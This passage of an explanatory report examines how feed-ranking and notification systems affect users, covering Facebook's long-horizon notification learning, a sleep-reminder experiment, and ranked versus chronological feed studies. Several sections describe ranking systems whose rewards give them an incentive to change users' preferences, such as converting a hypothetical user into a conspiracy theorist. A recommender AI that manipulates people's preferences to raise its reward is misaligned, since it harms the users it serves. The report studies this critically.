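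For each notification, the new system estimates the long-run reward of sending it and of not sending it. It sends the notification only if sending has the higher estimate by a large enough margin. The reward counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification. Facebook retrained the system every day on its latest results and had it try some actions at random to learn from them. The new system at first did no better than the old one but soon did better, and Facebook reported a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions.

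A second version decides when to notify the people who run Facebook Pages, using training data that spans several weeks. Earlier systems had made these people more active, but fewer of them clicked on the notifications. The second version raised daily, weekly and monthly activity without that drop in clicks. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's notification system had learned to send alerts that provoke people to comment instead of just clicking.

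This system has the kind of incentive Russell described. If some pattern of notifications makes people check Facebook more for months afterwards, finding that pattern increases the system's reward. But the system could get the same results without changing anyone, by learning who finds notifications useful. Gauci and colleagues write that the reward lets the model identify Page administrators who intend to stay active in the long term if notified. The researchers measured activity and did not test whether anyone's preferences had changed.

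None of this shows that Facebook uses long-horizon training to rank posts in Feed. Facebook listed notifications, suggestions from M (an assistant in its Messenger app) and video streaming quality as uses of the same software. The predictions Meta publishes for Feed are about responses to individual posts, though outsiders can't rule out that the parts it keeps private use a longer horizon.

### The sleep reminders

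A field experiment in China shows how a ranking system can gain from a change its owners meant to work against it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of the country's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, each under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

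For a week from 29 April 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these reminder videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Late-night use rose 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose 2.18%. The campaign had changed at most one of the around 400 videos the typical user sees in a day. Total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

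Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the system new information about its users' tastes. It had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and because it rarely showed them any, it had little data to correct the mistake. The reminders made it show them more. People watched, the system updated its predictions of what they liked, and their feeds became more engaging. On this account, the system got better at serving tastes that had not changed.

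Several findings support this. After the campaign, feeds contained more videos in the categories that fans of celebrity videos tended to watch, such as games, anime and sport, and fewer about books, cars and farming. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, didn't change. Users who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. didn't change their use either.

Other findings fit less well. If the system had discovered an unmet demand for celebrity videos, their share of recommendations should have grown the most. It rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share for games rose by almost 4%. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

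A third group that received reminders, but whose algorithm could not learn from the responses, would have helped separate the system's learning from changes in the users. Without one, the researchers cannot rule out that a few late nights became a habit and the algorithm merely followed it. They argue that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of reshaping their feeds, but people can also form habits around a feed that has just changed.

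The experiment is still the best evidence here that a small change to a real feed can have effects that last for weeks and work against its purpose. The change was meant to encourage sleep, but the ranking system was learning from what kept people watching, and nobody asked the users whether they were glad to have stayed up.

### Which preferences should count

If a recommender system can change its users' preferences, even a company that wants only to serve those users has to decide which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with a hypothetical user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. But if he did become one, he would always want to see them. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first conspiracy video gets −100 because he still dislikes it, and each later one gets +100. The total is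 positive by the third video, so a system that maximizes it will convert him.

Long-horizon recommender systems trained on clicks roughly judge each outcome by what the user wants at that moment, since that is what each click reflects. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others and find serious flaws in all eight.

| Whose judgement the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
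| The user's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| The user's at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence on how it develops | Often permits nothing but inaction |
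| The user's about the next step only | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the user, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the user could become | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Serving people's initial preferences can be bad for them, even though a system that does so would seem to gain nothing by altering those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him because it still serves the preferences he had when he made the request.

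The last rule in the table, the researchers' own proposal, permits influence only if every version of the user would prefer the result to having no system at all. This could allow a good tutor or therapist to change someone. It rules out conspiracy videos for Bob because his original self objects to them.

A designer can't decide which Bob to serve from the mathematics alone. The mathematics would be identical if the videos had taught Bob to enjoy exercise, which he had always hated, instead of turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would then side with the later Bob, so we can't discount the conspiracy theorist's preferences just because the system produced them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

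Several of these rules compare the system with doing nothing. That is simple for a notification, because the company can decide not to send it, but Facebook has to put the posts in a feed in some order. A random feed and a chronological one would expose people to different things, and might leave them with different tastes. The choice of baseline therefore determines which changes count as the ranking's influence.

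## Political opinion when ranking is switched off or on

Two large experiments have compared ranked and chronological feeds to measure how ranking affects political opinion. In 2020, academics working with Meta switched ranking off for thousands of Facebook and Instagram users and detected no change in their political attitudes. In 2023, a team working without X's cooperation switched ranking off for some X users and on for others. Opinions moved to the right among users who had ranking switched on, but did not detectably change among those who had it switched off.

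Both teams measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Surveys usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Levi Boxell and colleagues found that the average gap in the United States rose from about 25 in 1978 to about 50 in 2020. Nearly all of the increase came from people feeling colder towards the other party.

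People's opinions can shift without affecting issue polarization, the distance between the two sides' policy views. If a Democrat and a Republican both move by the same amount toward wanting stricter immigration rules, each is further to the right, but they are as far apart on the issue as before. Their feelings about each party and the way they vote may also stay the same.

### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

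Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the 2020 experiment in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the platforms' usual ranking.

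According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce affective and issue polarization. They also expected its users to know less about the campaign and participate less in politics.

People spent about a fifth less time on the platforms when ranking was switched off. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79), according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. People with the chronological feed spent some of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube.

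On Facebook, political posts made up 13.5% of participants' feeds on average, and the chronological feed raised that share by about 15%. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from sources with opposing politics fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences made up a larger share.

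This mixed result fits the leaked documents' description of the ranking at that time. Facebook demoted some misleading posts, so removing the ranking let more of them through. The ranking also gave comments a high weight, which helps posts that start arguments.

Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout. David Lazer, one of the researchers, interpreted the project's findings to mean that people look for posts that match their views and that ranking makes such posts easier to find (Fortune, 2023).

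The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, equivalent to 2 millimetres in the earlier comparison with men's height. The result therefore rules out a large average effect within three months, but not a slow one. The national gap grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over roughly 40 years, or less than 0.01 every three months. If Facebook's ranking had been adding to polarization at that rate, and switching it off had stopped the increase, the experiment would not have detected the difference.

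Polarization began rising decades before Facebook existed, so ranking is unlikely to have caused the whole trend. But the researchers suggested that three months might be too short to see an effect on polarization.

They also noted that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking continued to influence which posts those friends saw and passed on. Milli and colleagues add that ranking may affect attitudes by changing what people write. A participant who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts written by people competing for attention under the ranking.

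The result counts against a popular remedy, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, had suggested this as a way to improve the site. Tech Policy Press took the study as a sign that chronological feeds may not improve social media, and the increase in untrustworthy posts supports that. But a different ranking formula might do better than either feed in the study.

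### The emergency changes

Americans voted on 3 November 2020, about halfway through the experiment. False claims of electoral fraud then spread quickly on Facebook, and employees proposed an emergency change to the feed's ranking, as Roose and colleagues reported that month. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such temporary "break-glass" changes. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The changes also altered the ranked feed used as the experiment's control condition, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

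In their experiment, Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues later used a Meta dataset of widely shared links to count views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets. They found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Part of the difference between the feeds may have come from temporary measures, so the experiment may not show that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

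A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap between the feeds the emergency changes could explain. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equally long ranked feed contained 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is still fewer than 100. The correction should be smaller if the changes affected only the weeks after the election, and larger if false claims were surging at the time, because the changes would then have had a larger effect than the 24% fall suggests.

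The two figures also come from different methods. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets and compared two periods without a control group. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

The team behind the experiment replied that the emergency changes limit how far the results generalise but do not invalidate them. Random assignment supports this defence, because both groups lived through the same weeks and the difference between them still measures the effect of a chronological feed against the ranked feed Facebook was running. Bagchi and colleagues think the changes also affect the study's validity, because they altered the control condition partway through. On either view, the experiment is weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking than readers could have known in 2023.

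The dispute then turned to Meta's role. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that outsiders can't replicate findings that depend on a platform's own classifiers. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, judged that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its algorithm to look better. They do not show that Meta did so in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election.

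In another experiment from the same project, researchers cut the posts people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, far more than the fall that Bagchi and colleagues estimate. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen many such posts. The emergency changes to ordinary ranking are therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect of misinformation on attitudes, but they might have hidden effects of other kinds of post that they made less visible.

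### Switching ranking on and off on X

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one.

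The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Of those who had started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Of those who had started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed. The table gives each group's results in per cent.

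| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

The difference between the first two columns is the effect of switching ranking on. Support for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). People also became more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less likely to think well of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. The last two columns show the effect of switching ranking off, and none of those differences is statistically significant.

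To avoid singling out a few chance results, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 calculated from the reported figures. If switching ranking off had undone the effect of switching it on, the estimate would have been around −0.12, well outside that range.

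Neither switching ranking on nor switching it off changed partisanship or affective polarization. The estimates for the two outcomes combined were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. The X and Facebook experiments therefore had the same result on the outcome they both measured most directly.

The effect on opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The average effect of 0.12 is also imprecise because only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third of that size to nearly double it.

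### Accounts that people keep following

To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers collected the first 100 posts in each feed from participants who installed a browser extension. A language model labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
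| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones whether ranking was on or off. Participants who switched ranking on saw modestly more conservative posts, more posts from activists, and less than half as many posts from news outlets.

People who switched ranking on also began to follow different accounts. The conservative share of the accounts they followed was 0.17 standard deviations higher than among people who stayed on the chronological feed, and the share belonging to conservative activists was 0.18 standard deviations higher. They followed liberal accounts and news outlets about as much as before. Switching ranking off did not significantly change whom people followed.

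If the ranked feed shows someone a conservative activist she has never heard of and she follows him, she will still see his posts after she returns to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues tested this by looking at the chronological feeds people would have seen at the end of the experiment. These feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had never switched.

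A chronological feed can therefore carry the effects of earlier ranking, so switching ranking off may show no effect even if ranking has influenced people. For example, ranking might move new users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in the first few weeks, and the accounts they have followed might then keep their opinions there. If researchers switched ranking off for half of these users years later, both halves would still have opinions shifted by 0.12, and the difference between them would be zero. The difference would also be zero if ranking had never affected anyone. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to study people who have not yet used the ranked feed.

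The same reasoning applies to the 2020 Facebook experiment, because participants had already used a ranked feed for years. The chronological feed still drew on the friends, groups and Pages they had accumulated in that time. The experiment measured what happens when such people lose ranking for three months, so it can't show how they would have turned out if they had never had it.

The table of opinions offers some support for this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched ranking on gave answers close to those of people who had been using it all along. For example, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.9% in the first group and 41.0% in the second, against 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. One would expect this if ranking changes people's opinions early and the opinions then stay the same. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the match could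 be a coincidence.

Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, reports the result as a sign that algorithms can have a lasting effect on people. The experiment did not show this directly, because nobody in it had ranking switched on and then off again. Opinions shifted in one group and failed to shift back in a different one. Returning the 580 to their chronological feeds and surveying them a few months later would have tested the idea.

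The evidence that the newly followed accounts caused the change in opinion is indirect. Switching ranking on changed both which accounts people followed and what they thought, but the ranked feed itself might have persuaded them first, and they might then have followed activists because they already agreed with them. The results on followed accounts also come from a smaller group, which included only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed.

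Gauthier and colleagues think their account may explain why leaving a platform sometimes has political effects when switching off its ranking does not. Someone who deactivates Facebook also stops seeing posts there from the people and pages they follow. A 2018 experiment found that deactivation reduced an index of political polarization, but the index included questions about what news people had seen, and affective polarization alone did not clearly fall. In 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported support for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the account but add little support for it.

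### Other explanations

The two experiments differ in much more than whether ranking was switched on or off. About half of the posts in the X feeds are political, compared with only 13.5% in the Facebook feeds, although the teams classified posts differently. A change in ranking can therefore affect more political posts on X. X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user does not follow.

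However, differences between platforms can't explain the asymmetry within X, where the same company ran the same two feeds in the same weeks and switching ranking off still had no measurable effect. The better rival explanation is that the people who switched it on differed from those who switched it off. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. On average, they were slightly older and better educated than the others, and they used X more often and more for hard news.

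Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match them in these respects, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that the groups may still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much people want to control what they see. Someone who avoids ranking because it easily influences her would show a larger effect than the typical user. The 0.12 estimate comes only from people who had opted out of ranking, so it may not apply to the three-quarters who had accepted the default.

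The timing of an experiment also matters. Facebook's experiment took place during a presidential campaign, when many people had already made up their minds, while participants in the X experiment answered questions about events still unfolding. Feeds also change over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed using records of who retweeted whom, and finds that the switch raises engagement in about a third of the months. On Facebook, news became much less visible between 2021 and 2024, as Talaga and colleagues found, so the feed that Guess and colleagues tested no longer exists.

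Elon Musk had bought X less than a year before the experiment, but the experiment cannot show whether the ranking favoured conservatives on purpose. Musk endorsed Trump only in July 2024, about a year after the experiment, and an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts under its previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offers a simpler explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He says the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political posts in that place and year tended to be conservative. If he is right, a similar algorithm could push users to the left elsewhere.

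Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. The Facebook study concentrated on polarization, knowledge and participation, while the X study added policy priorities and current events. An algorithm that moved everyone slightly to the right would change the average opinion but not the distance between the parties, so a measure of polarization would not detect the shift. Gauthier and colleagues also expect opinions on current issues to shift faster than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to change, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of them works. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that affective polarization did shift when researchers changed the position of hostile posts in X's feed.

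Both experiments used volunteers, as any ethical version must. The Facebook participants were unusually heavy users, and in the project's parallel study of reshared posts, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation took part. The X participants belonged to a survey panel and were paid a few dollars. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may read more critically than usual, or may be people who enjoy giving their opinions. This should not create a difference between randomly assigned groups, but it makes it less certain that the effect would be the same size among other users.

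### Beliefs or preferences

The X experiment is good evidence that switching ranking on can change political opinions. It is harder to tell whether ranking changed anyone's preferences, because most of the questions mixed what people want with what they believe.

Participants who called the investigations into Trump an attempt to stop his campaign were describing what they thought the prosecutors were doing. A person can change her mind about that after reading new claims, true or false, and still care just as much about the rule of law. Similarly, someone who reads that Zelensky has wasted foreign aid may think less of him and still want the same things for Ukraine.

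Policy priorities are closer to preferences, since they concern what people want the government to deal with, but they too depend on beliefs. A feed full of posts about crime can convince someone that crime is rising. She may then rank it above health care, even though she has always wanted the government to deal with the worse problem first. The feed may also just make her more likely to think of crime when she takes the survey.

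The test described earlier would give people the same facts and options, then check whether their choices still differed months later. Gauthier and colleagues instead surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, when those who had switched ranking on had just been reading the ranked feed. Their answers could reflect new beliefs, a passing mood or a new preference. Partisanship and warmth towards the parties, which depend less on the week's news, stayed the same. This suggests that beliefs and attention account for most of the change, though seven weeks may be too short for deeper loyalties to shift.

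The accounts people followed are the strongest sign of a more lasting effect, because following is a choice that shapes what a person reads afterwards. But a user who follows a conservative activist may have come to like such posts, or may have found an account she would have followed years earlier if X had shown it to her.

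## Political hostility when posts are reordered

A platform that wants less hostility in its feed can keep ranking posts with its prediction models but reward different posts, or it can change which posts the models rank. Researchers have tested both approaches since 2018, mostly by measuring affective polarization, the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties.

### News from the other side

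Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, changed the news available to Facebook's ranking without changing the ranking itself. In February and March 2018, 37,494 Americans who had clicked on a Facebook advertisement completed a survey. At the end, a randomly chosen third saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC. Another third saw buttons for up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and the rest got no offer. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, but about half of those who got an offer subscribed to at least one outlet.

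About two months later, participants rated the parties on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. The gap between their ratings was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered news from the other side than among people offered news from their own. For those who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates the difference at 0.96 degrees.

Participants' opinions about issues and politicians did not change. Levy suspects that they came to understand the other side's arguments better, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021). The 2023 experiment on X found the opposite pattern, with switching ranking on changing opinions on current issues but not feelings about the parties.

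A subset of 1,835 people also installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Participants offered outlets from the other political side saw substantially fewer posts from those outlets than participants offered outlets from their own side. This was partly because they had subscribed to fewer outlets and used Facebook less. Facebook's ranking also showed them fewer posts from the outlets they did subscribe to, probably because it predicted they would be less interested.

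Levy concludes that the algorithm may increase polarization by limiting exposure to opposing news. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody saw the posts that Facebook had filtered out.

### Fewer reshares, fewer like-minded sources

Two of the 2020 experiments that academics ran with Meta altered the feed. In one, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months. Facebook's own researchers had found misinformation unusually common among reshares, so removing them looked promising. Users saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news overall and ended up knowing less about the news. Polarization and other political attitudes did not change significantly.

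The other experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme because their feeds mostly contain posts from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For a random half, they lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's politics, including posts that weren't political. Over three months, posts from like-minded sources averaged 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from politically mixed sources filled the remaining space.

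None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, though the experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations. This result undermines the popular account of Facebook as an echo chamber that divides people. So does the study's finding that only about a fifth of American users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

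But the experiment changed whose posts people saw much more than how hostile those posts were. Political posts made up about 7% of the median American user's feed, so many of the posts people stopped seeing were presumably not about politics. The average participant saw only about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of roughly 255 posts. Nyhan and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded posts. Showing people more of them might have increased polarization, even though showing fewer did not reduce it.

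### Moving hostile posts on X

A more targeted method is to pick out hostile posts, whoever wrote them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

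A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feed before they saw it. The extension made no changes for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study.

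The table compares each group with its control group. All the feelings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
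| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The confidence intervals for the two effects after the experiment, 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, only just exclude zero. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

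Adding a few hostile posts seems to have had as much effect as removing many. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 10.6%, or roughly 17, were hostile before the changes began. The group shown less hostility therefore saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day, and the group shown more saw about four more. This would fit the suspicion that increasing hostile content does more harm than reducing it does good, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

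Piccardi and colleagues ran the last survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change in warmth outlasted the week. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the surveys inside the feed. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer, and the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

The researchers found no significant effect on engagement. People who had hostile posts moved down in their feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These rates are 16% and 38% lower. A company would care about differences of that size if they were real, but the study was too small to tell whether they were.

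Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts from the feeds because of concerns about censorship. But participants in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts, so moving a post far enough down the feed had nearly the same effect as removing it.

### What bridging-based ranking rewards

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called Diverse Approval. A language model estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find a post, and does the same for an average Democrat. The lower rating is the post's bridging score, and a post needs at least a 3 to qualify.

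| Post | Average Republican | Average Democrat | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Democratic politicians | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on Republican politicians | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Report on a new clinic for veterans | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A feed that ranks by what a typical Republican would find engaging puts the attack on Democrats first, because it scores 5 and the clinic post scores 3. A bridging feed puts the clinic post first for everyone. X also uses bridging in Community Notes, which attaches users' explanatory notes to posts, and Meta has previously used it as a signal for ranking comments.

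Other versions use software to score a post's text for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect and reasoning, instead of predicting who will like it. A polite post can still appeal to only one side, so the two methods may select different posts.

Neither method measures whether a post is true or important. An accurate report of corruption in one party may get a 5 from that party's opponents and a 2 from its supporters, and Diverse Approval would then reject it. Vendrov and Nixon's worry about filters that hide justified anger applies here too.

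### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition for alternative rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of randomly assigned American users. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group who kept the platforms' usual ranking.

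Two of the rankings only changed the order of posts and comments. Uprank Bridging moved up those with constructive language, and a second version also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material. The other three brought in new posts. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties. Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as one in which a well-known liberal expressed doubts about immigration. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

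The first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and the rest are in minutes a day. A dagger (†) marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
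| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the warmth scales with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the warmth scales alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, which was significant only at the looser 10% level. About half of the reduction in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

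The researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankings affected none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the 5% threshold by luck. All five rankings point towards less polarization, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share a control group.

The evidence for Facebook in particular is weaker. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the effect on polarization was 0.015 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Excluding only people who used X for more than five minutes a week left the estimate at 0.027, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on X.

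The time-spent figures in the last row of the table are also misleading. They almost exactly match a separate estimate for the two Uprank rankings combined, whereas a simple average of the five rankings gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The reported increase of 0.32 minutes on X may therefore mainly reflect the Uprank rankings. Diverse Approval, which fits the definition of bridging most closely, reduced time on X by half a minute a day and had no significant effect on polarization.

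Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, measured by whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the worst effect on experience. Stray and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the worse experience: news is often depressing, people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and the added posts came from accounts users had not chosen to follow.

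The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. They didn't improve knowledge of the news either, even when the researchers added news to the feed. Trust in other people rose slightly.

### Who stayed in the experiment

Recruiters screened more than 250,000 people to find these participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025, though more had answered a survey just before the November election. Among those in the analysis, 53% completed at least one of these two surveys.

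People in the treatment and control groups dropped out at almost the same rate, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people left each group, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between the groups. But those who remained were willing to keep unfamiliar software on their computers for months, and they may respond to a feed differently from other people.

Participants also had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing in Chrome on a computer. Most people look at social media mainly on phones, where the extension didn't work, so the experiment can't show how phone users would respond. Its participants presumably also saw many unaltered posts on their phones.

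### Whether the effects are too small to matter

After months of altered feeds, the gap between the parties on the warmth score was still almost 39 degrees. Empathy with opponents and support for violence, which arguably matter more than that score, did not change. A platform that altered its feeds this way would also have to accept that people spend less time on Facebook and are slightly less happy.

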